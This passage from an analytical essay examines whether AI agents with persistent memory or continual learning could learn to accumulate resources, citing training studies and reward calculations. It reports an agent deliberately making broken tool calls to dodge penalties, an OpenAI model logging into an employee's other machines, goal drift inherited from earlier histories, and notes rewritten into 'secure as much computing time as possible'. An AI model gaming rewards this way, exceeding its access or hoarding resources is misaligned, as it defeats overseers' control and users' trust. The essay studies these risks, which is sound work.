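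Developers could also train a model on short episodes and rely on the software around it, which Chen and colleagues call the *harness*, to help it complete long projects. The harness runs the model's tools, stores its notes and helps it recover from errors, and a better harness lets the same model complete longer tasks. But OpenAI's models had trouble remembering instructions on long runs until OpenAI trained them to do so. A model that runs for days after practising only on short tasks might be less inclined to accumulate but more likely to forget what its user has forbidden.

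Carlsmith thinks people may well train AI systems with long-term goals anyway, partly because the alternatives may not be competitive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report that Alibaba's flagship model improved from 52.5% to 58.5% on a test of building software projects after about three days of training on long tasks. A company that kept its episodes short would need another way to get that improvement.

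## Do persistent memory and continual learning remove the difference?

A company could also keep its training episodes short and try to improve the agent after training ends. It could let the agent carry notes from one task to the next (*persistent memory*) or keep updating its weights while customers use it (a form of *continual learning*). Either would give an AI system some of the continuity of a human life.

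That continuity can reinforce saving only if something the agent has stored still exists later and the rewards it then brings change the agent's weights.

| | Later rewards from the store leave the weights alone | Later rewards from the store change the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The store disappears after each task | Ordinary episodic training | Nothing, since a store that is gone can't bring rewards |
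| The store persists | A deployed assistant with a memory but fixed weights | Training across linked sessions; continual learning in use |

Someone who saves money, benefits from the savings and becomes more inclined to save belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. An assistant with fixed weights may benefit from its notes for years, but that benefit can't make it more inclined to keep them.

An agent that buys the 20-point tool at the start of a 30-step episode gets back 14.5 points by the end, so training discourages the purchase. Suppose instead that the tool survives and training also counts rewards from the next two episodes, weighted by 0.6 and 0.36, the weights Jiang and colleagues used to link several attempts at one task. The tool then returns 14.5 + 0.6 × 15 + 0.36 × 15 = 28.9 points, so training favours buying it.

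### Memory with fixed weights

Keeping experience can help an agent a great deal even if its weights never change. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a small language model streams of related tasks, such as 22 bugs in one code library or 44 faulty queries to one database. Its memory held transcripts of earlier attempts, up to a fixed amount of text. The best way of choosing transcripts raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. The model spent less time looking things up, but it often skipped checks that the new task needed.

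One agent's knowledge can also help another. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), new agents that received an earlier agent's scripts needed 30% fewer steps to make an iron shield and 26% fewer to cook meat. In a related test, new agents inherited different amounts of an earlier agent's memory. Those given only memory from before the earlier agent made a crucial discovery did no better than agents given no memory.

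Adding to an agent's memory can make it perform worse. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested a model with fixed weights on a stream of code repairs. An agent that never updated its skills scored 0.775. The score rose to 0.816 when the agent stored new skills by type of task and retrieved them only for that type, but fell to 0.713 when it put them all in one shared memory.

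Mirtaheri and colleagues also used GRPO to change the weights after each set of 16 attempts at a task, which raised the success rate a little further, to 51.6%. This experiment doesn't belong in the bottom right-hand cell, even though the memory persisted and the weights changed, because no update rewarded the model for filling its memory. A fixed rule decided what went into the memory, and all 16 attempts that GRPO compared had the same memory, so a good memory gave none of them an advantage. Training could only reward the model for using its memory well.

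*MDSKILL* (2026) describes a similar system: a bank of written skills grows throughout training, while reinforcement learning maximises the return of each trajectory separately. A memory store can persist across thousands of episodes without any episode's reward depending on what the agent leaves for the next.

### Training an agent to keep notes

To reinforce saving notes, training has to credit a note with the success of a later task. *SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this with chains of three related tasks, ordered from easier to harder. After the first and second tasks, the model rewrites a document of useful skills, the only thing it can carry into the next task. Its actions during a task earn only that task's reward. Each rewrite earns only the rewards of later tasks, multiplied by 0.6 for each task of delay. If every task earns a reward of 1, the first rewrite gets a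 return of 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96 and the second gets 0.6.

The trained model succeeded on 84.4% of simulated shopping tasks and 54.6% of science experiments, compared with 77.3% and 46.1% for the best rival method. Lu and colleagues then tested it on household chores in chains of different lengths. Its success rate rose from 83.6% with chains of two tasks to 87.5% with chains of six, twice as long as any in training. The skill of writing useful notes therefore kept working past the point where reward had stopped. The result is weaker evidence about motivation, because the software tells the model to rewrite the document after each task, so the model never has to decide whether notes are worth keeping.

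Every chain starts with an empty document, so the real boundary is the end of the third task. The discount of 0.6 also shortens the effective horizon to two and a half tasks. Actions within a task earn only that task's reward, so an agent that bought the 20-point tool while working would get credit for only 14.5 points, even if the tool lasted for the whole chain.

*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer chains. A model reads a long conversation divided into sessions and adds, changes or deletes entries in a memory. After the last session, another model answers questions using only the memory. The first model is then rewarded for each session's entries according to the answers that depended on that session. It can therefore be rewarded after session 32 for a fact it recorded in session 1, provided it hasn't deleted that fact since.

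This creates a problem for GRPO. Suppose two attempts reach session 20, one with excellent notes and the other with poor ones. If the second handles session 20 better but still ends with a lower score, training may discourage what it did well in that session. Yan and colleagues therefore rerun some sessions several times from the same saved memory and compare only those reruns. The reward for a rerun comes from the memory immediately after that session, so this part of the training has a short horizon, while the questions at the end provide a long-horizon reward.

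They also lengthened the chains in stages, from 8 sessions to 16 and then 32. When they started with 32, the answer score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, peaked at 0.47 and then fell to 0.27. By then the memory lacked more than 70% of the evidence needed to answer the questions. With staged training, the score settled at about 0.50 and the share of missing evidence stayed below 7%. Credit assignment over long periods is possible, but the model first had to learn to keep a usable memory over short ones.

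The reward also includes a penalty when the memory exceeds a set fraction of the conversation's length. Suppose the limit is 10% and the conversation is 10,000 tokens long. A memory of 3,000 tokens is 2,000 over the limit, which is a fifth of the conversation. With the penalty weight that worked best, 0.3, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.06. The extra notes are worth keeping only if they raise the answer score by more than that. Yan and colleagues found that a moderate penalty gave better answers than no penalty, because a smaller memory contained less clutter.

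In Memory-R2, the boundary is the end of one conversation. The model only takes notes on the conversation and can't influence it, so it can gain only information.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained a model that both acts and takes notes. The tasks were shopping, repairing software, researching questions and building machine-learning models. During each task, the software could clear the model's context, but files in its workspace survived. The task reward applied to all the model's actions, including writing those files. The average success rate rose from 17.4% to 54.4%.

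The model also used its files more as training went on. It chose to store something, looked it up later and used it in 8.0% of episodes early in training and 20.9% near the end. When the researchers blanked the files at the first clearing, the success rate fell by 14.1 percentage points, so the notes were contributing to the results. When they excluded note-writing from the weight updates, the average success rate was only 21.1%.

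But each episode starts with a new workspace. Memory stored there survives when the model's context is cleared, but the software deletes it when the episode ends. For the purposes of the table, this is ordinary episodic training with long episodes.

### Weight updates from live use

Besides training its coding model, Composer, on long tasks, Cursor trains it on its work for real customers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it if it passes. In one comparison of versions, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

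Users' feedback typically arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor also wants nearly all its data to come from the version it is currently training, because data from older versions make training harder. Consequences that appear weeks after an action are therefore unlikely to reinforce it. If Composer left a useful script in a customer's files and used it successfully the following month, the customer's approval would most naturally reinforce what Composer did that month.

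The window may lengthen, since Jackson and colleagues expect agents to do longer tasks in the background, with users checking in every few hours or less often. They are adapting the training to this slower feedback, which they expect to be clearer because users will judge a complete result.

Live training can also reinforce behavior nobody intended. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems. Live training could similarly reinforce a habit of acquiring access if that access improved users' responses within the hour.

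*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an even shorter delay for personal assistants. A separate model scores each of the assistant's actions by what comes next, such as the user's reply or the result of running a command. For example, if the user asks the same question again, this counts against the previous answer. With simulated users, the assistant learned their preferences in about ten sessions. But the software excludes requests for organising memory from the training data, so no reward reinforces any note-keeping, even though the assistant's weights may change every day.

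Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, divide a deployed agent's state into weights and persistent memory, and aim for the best average performance over a whole stream of tasks. Their method changes the weights. The agent does each task once and gets one piece of feedback from the user. When idle, it retries the task in isolated copies of the original files and scores these attempts itself, using the user's feedback as a guide. Later tasks never use those copies, so an attempt that left the files in better order for later tasks would get no credit for success on them.

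*Sleep-Time Training* (2026) uses idle periods to repair past attempts and train the model on the results, while *CLaaS* (2026) stores live attempts and updates the model from them. In all of these systems, experience from use can change the weights. But the comparison with humans requires tracing a reward back to something the agent saved several tasks earlier, which is much harder.

### One continuing stream

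Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a much more complete break with short episodes. They think that training on human data is not enough for many important tasks, and that future agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. Such an agent would learn in a long, continuing stream, and might take steps that bring no immediate benefit, or even do some harm at first, but contribute to long-term success.

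Buying the 20-point tool is a step of this kind. If an agent learned from one stream of 300 steps, training could credit the purchase with the full 149.5. Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the agent's experience of its environment instead of from people's judgements in advance. This would help distant consequences count, because a person who approves a plan today gives one reward, whereas a company's monthly sales, for example, can provide rewards or penalties for years.

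*Welcome to the Era of Experience* describes a direction for research, while *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) examines how close existing work has come to an agent that learns throughout one continuing life. The second paper lists ten desirable properties for such an agent. It should learn as it goes, without resets or being told when one task ends and another begins. It should keep old skills while remaining able to learn new ones, within fixed limits on storage and computation. It should also remember things for as long as they may be useful and give credit to actions whose results come much later. The remaining properties include predicting what actions will lead to and weighing delayed or risky outcomes.

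Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which a single agent has all ten properties. But they don't claim that each property is unsolved, and they call the ten desirable rather than necessary. Some small systems already learn without resets. Meinert and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned throughout a single run in a simple simulated world while the rewards changed without warning. Learning to accumulate mainly requires a lasting store and credit for delayed results, so an agent might do it long before anyone builds one with all ten properties.

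An episode boundary matters if the agent or the learning software relies on a signal that marks it, or if a reset returns the world to an earlier state, lets the agent practise the same situation repeatedly or erases the consequences of its actions. A company could record a year of uninterrupted work as one episode or as 365, and the agent would learn the same things as long as the software ignored the divisions. Carlsmith similarly argues that an incentivized episode need not match what developers call an episode, but what the agent can find out also matters. If a reset refills an exhausted supply every night, the agent never discovers that using everything today leaves nothing for tomorrow. It therefore has no reason to learn to save, even if rewards from many days count towards its return.

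Continual learning is also difficult. New learning can damage old skills, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*, and a network that has learned a lot can gradually lose its ability to learn more. Companies can avoid both problems by keeping the weights fixed and giving the agent a notebook, so they have a reason to prefer the bottom left-hand cell.

### How notes can change an agent's goals

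An agent in that cell can still change what it pursues, because its notes are part of the input that determines its behaviour. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested this with a simulated hedge fund in which language models had the goal of maximising profit. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when given a history in which a weaker model had already drifted, they often continued the drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* also warns that an agent could mistake an instrumental goal for its main one, like a researcher who comes to think the literature review is the whole project.

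Summaries could make this mistake more likely. Suppose an agent notes, "I reserved extra computing time because the tests were slow." A week later it shortens the note to "Reserve extra computing time," and then rewrites it as "Always secure as much computing time as possible." An agent that reads this will gather computing time without knowing why, and may keep doing so when the tests are fast. In Kokotajlo's account, training gradually removes the reasoning that connects resources to the task. Here, two rewrites would remove it without any weight updates. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a milder form of this danger, in which repeated summarising changes how strong a recorded preference seems.

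Experiments confirm that memories can distort behaviour, although none has shown an agent becoming greedy in this way. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with no memories, neutral memories and biased ones. The biased memories led every model tested to make considerably worse choices about how to use its tools, while neutral ones had little effect. The problem persisted even when only a small fraction of the retrieved memories were biased.

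In *ContextEcho* (2026), models' tone and self-presentation sometimes changed during long coding sessions. Replacing the session's history with a summary did not reliably restore their original behaviour. Across 169 such replacements, the average change was close to zero. The tests on 23 models used transcripts from other models, so they do not show how far each model would drift over a session of its own.

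A goal that exists only in an agent's notes can be removed by correcting or deleting them, whereas a human desire such as a love of money doesn't depend on a written record. If the behaviour stops once the notes are changed, the agent was following a bad instruction. But methods such as Sleep-Time Training use an agent's experience in use to change its weights. If that experience includes many occasions on which the agent followed a distorted note and its user was satisfied, training could make the habit permanent, and deleting the note afterwards would no longer remove it.

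### What an agent can keep

The stores in these studies hold transcripts, facts, skills and scripts. Such information is worth accumulating only up to a point, because an agent has to find the right note at the right time and irrelevant notes get in the way, as they did in the shared memory for code repairs. This makes information a poor substitute for money, since a bank balance of any size fits on one line and doesn't make anything else harder to read. Training on a store of notes rewards an agent for being selective.

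The closest thing to money is the budget in Luo and colleagues' shopping tasks. In one, the agent has $410 for six purchases, and after spending $100 on cake mix it records that $310 remains. But each task has only one correct sequence of purchases, and a wrong purchase ends the episode. The agent can't choose to save more, and leftover money has no further use.

No published study seems to have examined whether deployed agents keep money, permissions or reputation from task to task, or whether keeping them affects later training. Permissions are probably the easiest to carry over. An assistant on someone's own computer can use whatever access the owner leaves in place, and a working password in a notes file gives it access as well as information. Luo and colleagues keep private credentials outside the area where their agent works, so it has no chance to collect them during training. Agents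 in real use may have that chance, as shown by the OpenAI model that logged into other machines belonging to the same employee.

Reputation is harder to assign to a particular agent. Customers form opinions of a product such as Composer from the work of thousands of copies running at once. One copy's good work may make customers more willing to trust the others with larger jobs. But the feedback on a single edit doesn't measure that trust, and Cursor may have replaced the model's weights several times before that trust leads to a larger job.
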